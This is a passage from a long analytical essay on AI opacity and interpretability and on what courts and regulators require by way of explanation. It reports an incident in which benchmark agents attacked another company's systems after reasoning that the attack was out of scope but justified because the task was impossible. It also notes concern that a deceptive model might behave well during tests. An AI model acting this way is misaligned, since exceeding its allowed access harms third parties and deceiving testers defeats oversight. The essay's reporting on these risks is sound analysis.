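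Both cases fit 1a3orn's objection to the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices". *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that confusion is a feature of the confused person, not of the thing itself. Investigating Thompson's circuit changed only what Thompson knew about it. 1a3orn adds that the phrase does practical harm by leading people to look for alternative designs that are easier to interpret and probably don't exist.

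The complaint is justified when people use "inscrutable" to mean "nobody has explained this yet". But 1a3orn also writes that everything can be understood, which is a claim about all future methods and needs as much evidence as the opposite claim. Some of the difficulty is in the problem itself, because the theorems on finding circuits hold regardless of who studies the model.

### Whether people are impressed by what they can't understand

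The sociologist David Beer argues that people have come to value unknowability as a sign that a system is advanced. If so, developers have less reason to explain their models, because a clear explanation might make a model look ordinary. Campolo and Crawford cite examples from DeepMind, whose researchers wrote that AlphaGo's successor had mastered Go "without human knowledge" and whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called a related program's chess "chess from another dimension".

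Customers sometimes prefer a model they can understand to a more accurate one. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, built a neural network for a large insurance company but could not explain it to the client. He also offered a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to Nautilus, the company chose the rules, although its staff were good at mathematics and every percentage point of accuracy mattered to them.

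*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides the best-known evidence about the wider public. It combined data from several countries with six further studies that compared people's knowledge of AI with their willingness to use it. People who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, which statistically accounted for part of the link between lower knowledge and greater receptivity. The link was not explained by a belief that AI was more capable or more ethical.

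The link was strongest for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as giving emotional support, and did not hold for tasks that people don't associate with those qualities, such as analysing test results. This fits the explanation in terms of magic, since it is more astonishing for a machine to give emotional support than to analyse test results.

This is limited evidence about the effects of talk of mystery. People who know little about AI may differ from others in many ways, such as their education or their experience of new technology. Even if a sense of magic makes AI more attractive, hearing "nobody understands how it works" may not create that sense, and might frighten people instead. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read a news story with either that sentence or a more exact one, then comparing how much each group trusted the system and whom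 they would blame for a mistake.

Longoni also worked on the medical AI experiments described earlier, which seem to show the opposite. Brief explanations of how an algorithm recognises skin cancer made people *more* willing to use it. The two results are compatible if awe matters for a chatbot that writes poetry and reassurance matters for a medical test. A company could then profit from mystery in one product and apparent clarity in another, but customers' enthusiasm for either would not show how well anyone understood the model.

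### How mystery affects responsibility

Campolo and Crawford's most serious charge is that calling a system mysterious lets its makers avoid responsibility. If the system harms someone, they can say they couldn't have known it would. Its reputation for accuracy also discourages people from questioning its decisions, and those who want to object don't know where to start.

The argument is plausible, but Campolo and Crawford support it by analysing what people wrote and said. They don't show that the makers of a harmful system escaped blame because the public thought it mysterious. Saying "we don't understand it" could instead increase blame. If a lender admits it can't predict when its model will fail but uses the model anyway, customers may blame the lender more for knowingly taking the risk.

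People who make this excuse also treat every kind of ignorance as the same. Wang and Kosinski's readers did not need to understand the 4,096 scores to object to the choice of photographs. The hospital in Pittsburgh could find out, without reading the model's weights, why asthma patients had done well. A model's makers decide which data to use, what to test and where the model may be used, and they can answer for those decisions even if they can't explain the finished network.

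### Ignorance as a reason to hurry

People also call for more caution by saying that models are poorly understood. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that AI's makers don't understand how their creations work. He wrote that when a model summarises a document, its makers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another.

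That claim is about present methods and one kind of question, and Amodei gives examples of progress. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. They also traced some circuits. In one, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which then helps activate "Austin".

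Amodei argues that not understanding how models work makes several risks harder to deal with. Developers can't reliably rule out that a model would deceive them, since a deceptive model might behave well during tests. They find ways around a model's safety training only by trying them. Amodei wants interpretability to become an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would find most such problems, and would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, but worries that very powerful AI could arrive first, as early as 2026 or 2027.

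The proposals are moderate. Amodei asks for more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on selling chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two that they could partly use to work on interpretability. Amodei does not call for a halt, and thinks nobody could stop the technology's progress. Anthropic has an interest in these proposals because it sells AI models and hopes that being able to explain them will give it a commercial advantage. Readers therefore have a reason to check the claims, and the examples and dates make this fairly easy. For example, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

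Amodei also says that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is an exaggeration. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists did not work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. A footnote in Amodei's essay lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies and snowflakes. The better argument is that ignorance about AI systems could matter more than ignorance about a painkiller, because AI systems can act on their own and do far more kinds of things.

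Some people who share Amodei's concern reject his remedy, mechanistic interpretability. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of work have failed to give insight into how AI behaves because the field rests on a mistaken assumption. It notes that Google DeepMind had recently given less priority to sparse autoencoders. But "failed to provide insight" is also too strong. OpenAI's researchers explained the small circuit that a small model uses to close brackets, and used that explanation to predict a mistake the model then made.

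### Ignorance as a reason to stop

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted by Lawfare, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". This claim is about AI far more capable than people, not today's chatbots, and it doesn't rule out that people could someday understand AI.

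*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to the book, answers "No". It distinguishes levels of understanding. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields, although the gears obey quantum physics. Similarly, people who understand the weights, the activations and gradient descent may still not know why a model did something unexpected.

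Some writers compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. They say its engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in it, because they had put each one there for a reason. The comparison shows the difference between designing a program and training one. It doesn't fairly show how hard capable systems are to explain, since Deep Blue could only play chess. A program that learned chess by training would be a better match for Deep Blue.

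Yudkowsky and Soares also praise a 2024 success by researchers at Transluce, who asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger and got the answer 9.11. Some of the strongest activations were associated with the attacks of 11 September, with dates or with Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky added, however, that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

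The two writers guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be for the big problems in AI. Elsewhere on the same page, they say it has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, and admit that they didn't calculate this figure. Like Hilton's 0.01%, these numbers have no unit, so readers can learn from them only how pessimistic the writers are.

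Ignorance alone also can't support the book's thesis. If nobody knows what a superintelligent AI would do, nobody can be sure whether it would be safe or deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show that an AI grown in this way would almost certainly pursue goals that people could not survive. The hostile review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the magazine Reason, calls this an extraordinary claim and says that the book supports it with thought experiments and "unexamined premises".

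People don't have to be certain of a disaster to be justified in stopping. Aviation authorities don't let a new aircraft carry passengers until its makers have shown that it is safe, even if nobody has proved that it will crash. A similar policy for AI would be justified if developers couldn't rule out a catastrophe and the chance wasn't tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares say that better interpretability would not be a full solution, because reading what an AI is "thinking" doesn't let anyone change it as they wish.

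### Grown, not built

Several of these writers use the same metaphor. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard told Quanta Magazine that a gardener can water a tomato plant without knowing how it works. According to *New video from Palisade Research*, the main goal of a film by the AI safety organisation Palisade Research is to get people to understand that "AIs aren't programmed, they're grown".

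The "grown, not made" metaphor corrects a natural mistake. Trott suggests in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that the opacity of language models is hard to convey because people assume that somebody can explain any object humans have made. Someone who thinks programmers wrote each of a chatbot's answers will also misjudge who is to blame for a bad one. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which started calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. To understand that episode, people need to know whether the developers had instructed Grok to behave that way or whether the behaviour came from its training.

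But calling models "grown" can also mislead people into thinking that no one can look inside them. The metaphor describes how a model gets its weights. Researchers who have those weights can do what no gardener can do with the cells of a tomato plant: read the state of every neuron, change one, and run an exact copy of the model to see what difference it makes.

### The claim that the problem was solved

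In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the US president and later the UK Parliament that AI models were no longer opaque. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the firm as saying that advocates of AI safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm claimed this ensured "the integrity" of open-source models. The British version, Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, was submitted to a House of Lords committee inquiry. It also argued that open-source models let academics work without the restrictions of commercial licences.

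In this statement, "resolved" would have to mean that people with a model's weights could easily answer any important question about it. OpenAI published evidence against this in the same year, when most of its automatic descriptions of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly. The statement also conflated opacity from secrecy with opacity from complexity, but publishing a model removes only the first.

Researchers objected strongly. Neel Nanda said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and that it wasn't a reasonable misinterpretation. In 2024 Leo Gao of OpenAI said it was "quite accurate" that people don't understand how neural networks work. The signatories of the US letter included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later admitted that he hadn't proofread the letter, and called the statement "clearly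 incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had made the same claim at a forum in the US Senate and conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue.

This account comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose the firm's position on AI, but the admissions by Carmack and Casado support it. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody corrected the record with either government. Officials who relied on the statement would have concluded that one argument for safety rules no longer held, so the false claim of understanding could do harm in the same way as an exaggerated claim of mystery.

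Milder versions of the claim are easier to defend. On an IBM page, a writer who had never programmed reports discovering that people can see inside a language model "despite the 'black box' label", and that researchers learn more about it every day. Both statements are true, but readers would be wrong to conclude that people already understand most of what they see.

### Whether "function approximation" explains anything

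Describing a network in mathematical terms can also remove the mystery. In a 2024 essay, the programmer Zack Davis called neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators". A function approximator is a formula with numbers that someone adjusts to fit examples, as one fits a line to points on a graph. Davis thought that people who had read about AI mostly on the internet imagined training as raising a dangerous animal, whereas textbooks describe a method of fitting curves.

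Davis's main example is a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. It used an older method called Q-learning, which estimates

Q(state, action) = the points a player can expect from taking this action in this state

including later points, which count for less. In a simple game, a computer can keep these estimates in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each action. In Pong, however, the state includes the exact positions of both paddles and the position and speed of the ball, so the same state almost never occurs twice and the table is useless. The researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which could give similar estimates for similar states. To Davis, "we replaced a table with a function approximator" tells a reader much more than "it's like evolving a brain, and nobody knows how it works".

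If a network fits examples, people who want to know how it will fail should first look at the examples, as the pneumonia researchers did. Davis imagines a system that learns which actions increase the money in a bank account. It might learn to commit fraud, but that would not be mysterious, because fraud does increase the balance and nobody gave the system any other goal.

Critics replied that calling a network "just" a function approximator explains very little. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that one could equally call a tiger just a collection of atoms. The description is true, but it fits harmless and dangerous things alike. Others pointed out that the phrase "function approximator" brings to mind a smooth curve through a few points and leaves out how the network computes its answers. A network that plays chess well might do so by looking several moves ahead, and it would still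 be approximating a function.

The two exclusive-or networks from the beginning of this account, one that counts the inputs and corrects for "both" and one that adds two differences, show why the internal method matters. They agree on all four examples, but suppose someone enters an unexpected pair, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0:

| Network | Calculation for (2, 0) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and corrects | ReLU(2 − 2 × 1) | 0 |
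| Adds the differences | ReLU(2 − 0) + ReLU(0 − 2) | 2 |

Both networks approximate exclusive or. Knowing only that isn't enough to predict either result, but people who know how each network works can predict both.

Davis concedes that nobody has a detailed understanding of how such networks perform their tasks, and that this may create grave risks. Davis also asks people to say exactly which parts they do and don't understand, a request the essay's critics could accept. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to a cruder slogan, that AI can't be dangerous because it is "just math". They reply that human thought would then be just biochemistry.

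### Rewriting a news report

On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for Axios, wrote that the cleverest people in the field admit that they "can't fully control" AI "because they don't fully understand it". The sentence is short and worrying, and parts of it are right. Its parts need separate evidence, though:

| Words | What is unclear or missing | What the evidence supports |
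|---|---|---|
| "admit" | In the column, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that no one fully understands the *consequences* of AI, which is a different matter | Leading researchers have said elsewhere that they don't understand how the models work |
| "don't fully understand it" | People fully understand very few things, and the sentence names no question | Researchers with the weights can't yet explain most answers by the steps that produced them |
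| "can't fully control" | No standard of control | Developers can change what a model usually does, but can't guarantee that it will always follow instructions |
| "because" | No evidence that the lack of understanding causes the lack of control | It may contribute, but other causes are possible |

The word "because" is the weakest part of the claim. The column's example of lost control is an incident in July, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators could later read one agent's reasoning, where it had written that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. If that text reflects what drove the agent, its motive was visible. The investigation was difficult because there was too much evidence for people to read, so investigators had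 to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

A better understanding of the model might have revealed this tendency before the test. Limiting the agents' access to outside systems might also have prevented the attack, whether or not anyone understood them. The column doesn't provide the evidence to decide between these explanations, so an accurate sentence should leave out the "because":

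*AI companies can't yet explain most of their models' answers step by step, or guarantee that the models will follow instructions.*

This version still gives readers good reason to worry, and it lets them see what would make it false. Its two halves could need correcting at different times, the first once researchers can reliably trace most answers and the second once developers can prove that a model stays within its instructions.

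## What courts and regulators accept

Campolo and Crawford fear that the makers of a mysterious system can escape blame for the harm it does. Whether they can depends partly on the law. A company that owes someone an explanation may argue that its model is too complex to explain, or that its workings are a trade secret.

### Kroll's case against the plea

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that policymakers should not accept that some systems are bound to be inscrutable. An organisation that uses a system has decided that it suits some purpose, so it must have had reasons. Outsiders can ask what those reasons were, who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how anyone knows that the finished system does what it should. They can also study the system's inputs, outputs and results, often without the makers' help.

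Suppose a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. Kroll thinks a reviewer should reject the model because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. The reviewer can do this without understanding the model's calculations. Kroll calls it malpractice to deploy inadequate technology and then describe it as inscrutable.

Kroll's main example of studying results is ProPublica's review of COMPAS, the courts' secret risk score. Black defendants wrongly got a high-risk rating nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll explains that this follows mathematically if two groups have different arrest rates and a score has to mean the same risk for everyone. An example with invented numbers shows how:

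| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 30 |
| High-risk rating | 75, of whom 45 (60%) are arrested again | 25, of whom 15 (60%) are arrested again |
| Low-risk rating | 25, of whom 5 (20%) are arrested again | 75, of whom 15 (20%) are arrested again |
| High-risk rating among those not arrested again | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

Anyone with the ratings and the arrest records can calculate the last row. The formula behind the ratings is not enough, because the last row also depends on how often the police arrest people in each group.

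But a bank could document its model's purpose and publish the error rates for every group, and still not know why it refused one applicant. Kroll accepts this and opposes an individual right to explanation. An account of one decision doesn't show whether a system treats groups fairly, and a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can make people trust that answer more. These are good reasons to review results as well as explain decisions, but the applicant should still get an answer, because average error rates won't show whether the bank attached somebody else's debts to the application.

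Design records also reveal less about a trained model than about an ordinary program, because nobody chose the rule that training produced. Kroll writes that a system's mechanisms "can always be examined and explained", but for large networks there is good support only for the claim that they can be examined. The argument is stronger when it says that using such a model for a particular decision is a choice. For example, a bank that can't explain its refusals could have used a model it can read.

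### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons to people they refuse credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer finance, said in 2022 that this duty applied even if a lender's algorithm was too complex for the lender to identify its reasons. A legal commentary on JD Supra advised lenders to understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, and warned that using another company's model was no excuse.

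The reasons a lender gives have to be accurate as well as specific, so a lender that takes them from an explanation tool has to check that they reflect how the model made its decision. It can often do this by changing the input the tool identified and running the model again.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among the documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. Its official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covered many other subjects, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 withdrawn documents. Because the withdrawal was so broad, it is weak evidence that the bureau now accepts complexity as an excuse.

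Lenders must still give specific reasons, because a regulator cannot repeal a statute by withdrawing its guidance. The withdrawal removed the official statement that this duty has no exception for complex models. NCLC explains to consumer lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. A judge may find the circular's reasoning convincing but doesn't have to follow it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

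An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the phone company had refused her as a bad risk.

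A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what CK should receive. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. To let CK check all this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year.

The Vienna court then put its questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because a person could not easily understand either. The company had to explain the calculation however complex it was. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have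 changed if her data had been different.

Such an answer can be more useful than a formula, as in the case of the lender with the nine-parameter exclusive-or network. The network rejects an applicant who has another loan but hasn't moved house in the past year. The lender could tell her that it would have accepted her without the other loan, or if she had kept the loan and moved house. The second fact shows that the rule is absurd, and she can contest it without knowing how a neural network works.

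This standard also lets a company test a few plausible changes and report what happened. The judges did not ask for the *smallest* change that would have reversed the decision, which is hard to find for networks in general. The weakness is that the company chooses which changes to test, so it could tell an applicant something true but useless, such as that being ten years older would have helped.

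The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal, even if CK received a different one, and a simplified account based on equal weights would not be enough.

A trade secret does not automatically justify withholding information either. A company that claims one has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled this out. They left CK's own dispute to the national court, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

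However, the ruling covers only decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If a loan officer looks at the score but makes the decision themselves, the applicant may not have this right.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, partly fills that gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people who believe that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it still applies when a human makes the decision. These systems are listed in Annex III, which includes most programs that assess people's creditworthiness, but Article 86 excludes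 the section on critical infrastructure.

The organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation, but it may have bought the system from someone else. Article 13 therefore requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for their business customers to interpret the output. Neither article exempts complex models, though Article 86 allows exceptions in other EU or national law, which might protect some secrets.

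The dates are awkward. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, on a literal reading | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13, for systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

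The first date is uncertain in practice. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only parts of Chapter III, so it does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. If that argument fails, banks must give customers explanations more than a year before suppliers must give banks the information needed for those explanations.

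Under the same timetable, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the standards whose absence caused the delay, and that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared.

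People also disagree about how much Article 86 requires. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European federation of consumer groups BEUC, interprets it in the light of CK's case. BEUC wants explanations to cover the system's purpose, the data it used and how it reached the result, so that people can recognise a violation and complain. BEUC campaigned for this right, so it has reason to read it generously. The article mentions only the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR will usually apply instead for fully automated decisions. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

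### A secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin was much more tolerant of secrecy. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the maker of COMPAS would not reveal how the software weighted the answers.

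The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and because the judge had other reasons for the decision. But it ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that contain the scores to include warnings, among them that the maker keeps the weighting secret and that studies have raised concerns about how the scores classify minority offenders.

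This restricts use instead of providing an explanation. Checking the inputs would reveal a typing error but not a badly chosen weight. The secrecy was also avoidable, since a list of three rules predicts about as accurately as the secret model. Under the procedure that the EU's judges later required in CK's case, a court would have examined the weights before deciding whether Loomis could see them. CK's case arose under privacy law and Loomis's under fair-trial law, but there is more reason to examine the weights when a prison sentence is at stake than when a phone contract is.

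### Explanations for the people who make the rules

The judge in the Loomis case didn't know how COMPAS weighted the answers either. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) argues that the debate has focused too much on the people affected by decisions. Large institutions usually divide up the work of making decisions. For example, a legislature might want fewer people in jail before trial without an increase in crime. An agency turns that goal into criteria, and judges apply the criteria to each defendant. Each depends on explanations from the others.

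If the criteria are inside a trained model, the agency may not be able to tell the legislature what rule it has adopted. Strandburg thinks that information about a tool's design, performance and use can still do much, but not all, of what explanations normally do in rule-making, which supports a good part of Kroll's argument. When nobody can read the criteria, it is harder to judge whether they will work for unusual cases or new situations, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to work together.

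In the pneumonia project described earlier, doctors could object to the dangerous rule about asthma because they could read it in one of the models. An explanation for each patient would have come too late, since the hospital needed to find the fault before it used any model.

A warning like the one in Wisconsin doesn't solve this, because judges who read it learn that the score can be wrong but not for which defendants.

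### Usable reasons and accounts of the mechanism

Most of these rules require reasons that a person can act on, and none requires a company to explain individual weights to the people it refuses:

| Law or ruling | What someone must explain | To whom | Does complexity excuse silence? | Does secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for the refusal | The applicant | No, according to the withdrawn circular | Using another company's model is no excuse |
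| GDPR, after CK's case | How the company actually used the person's data | The person | No | Not automatically; an authority or court decides |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person | The article has no such exception | Only if another law provides an exception |
| AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret the output | The organisation using the system | The article has no such exception | Suppliers must still provide this information |
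| *State v. Loomis* | The score's limits | The sentencing judge | The case was about secrecy | Yes, if the judge doesn't rely on the score too heavily |

A model's mechanism matters mainly to people who check the reasons given for its decisions. A court examining a claimed trade secret may need the formula, and an engineer may need to look inside the model to find out whether a stated reason is the real one.

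The legal standard is in one respect higher than the standards interpretability researchers use, because a lender owes accurate reasons to every applicant it refuses. A method that found accurate reasons for 99% of refusals would be an extraordinary success in research, but a lender that used it on 100,000 refusals would still owe reasons to the remaining 1,000 applicants.

These duties determine who bears the consequences when a model can't be explained, but they don't show that every model can be. A US lender that convinces a court that nobody can find the reasons for its refusals has admitted that it can't meet its duty with that model, and the duty still applies.

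A bank that sorts loan applications with a language model could find many of the reasons for a refusal by testing altered versions of the application. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and suppliers replace the models often. Unless the bank has kept the exact version, the settings and the application, it may not be able to reproduce the refusal it has to explain. Kroll considers this problem avoidable too, because engineers can design a program to repeat its results exactly even if it uses random numbers.
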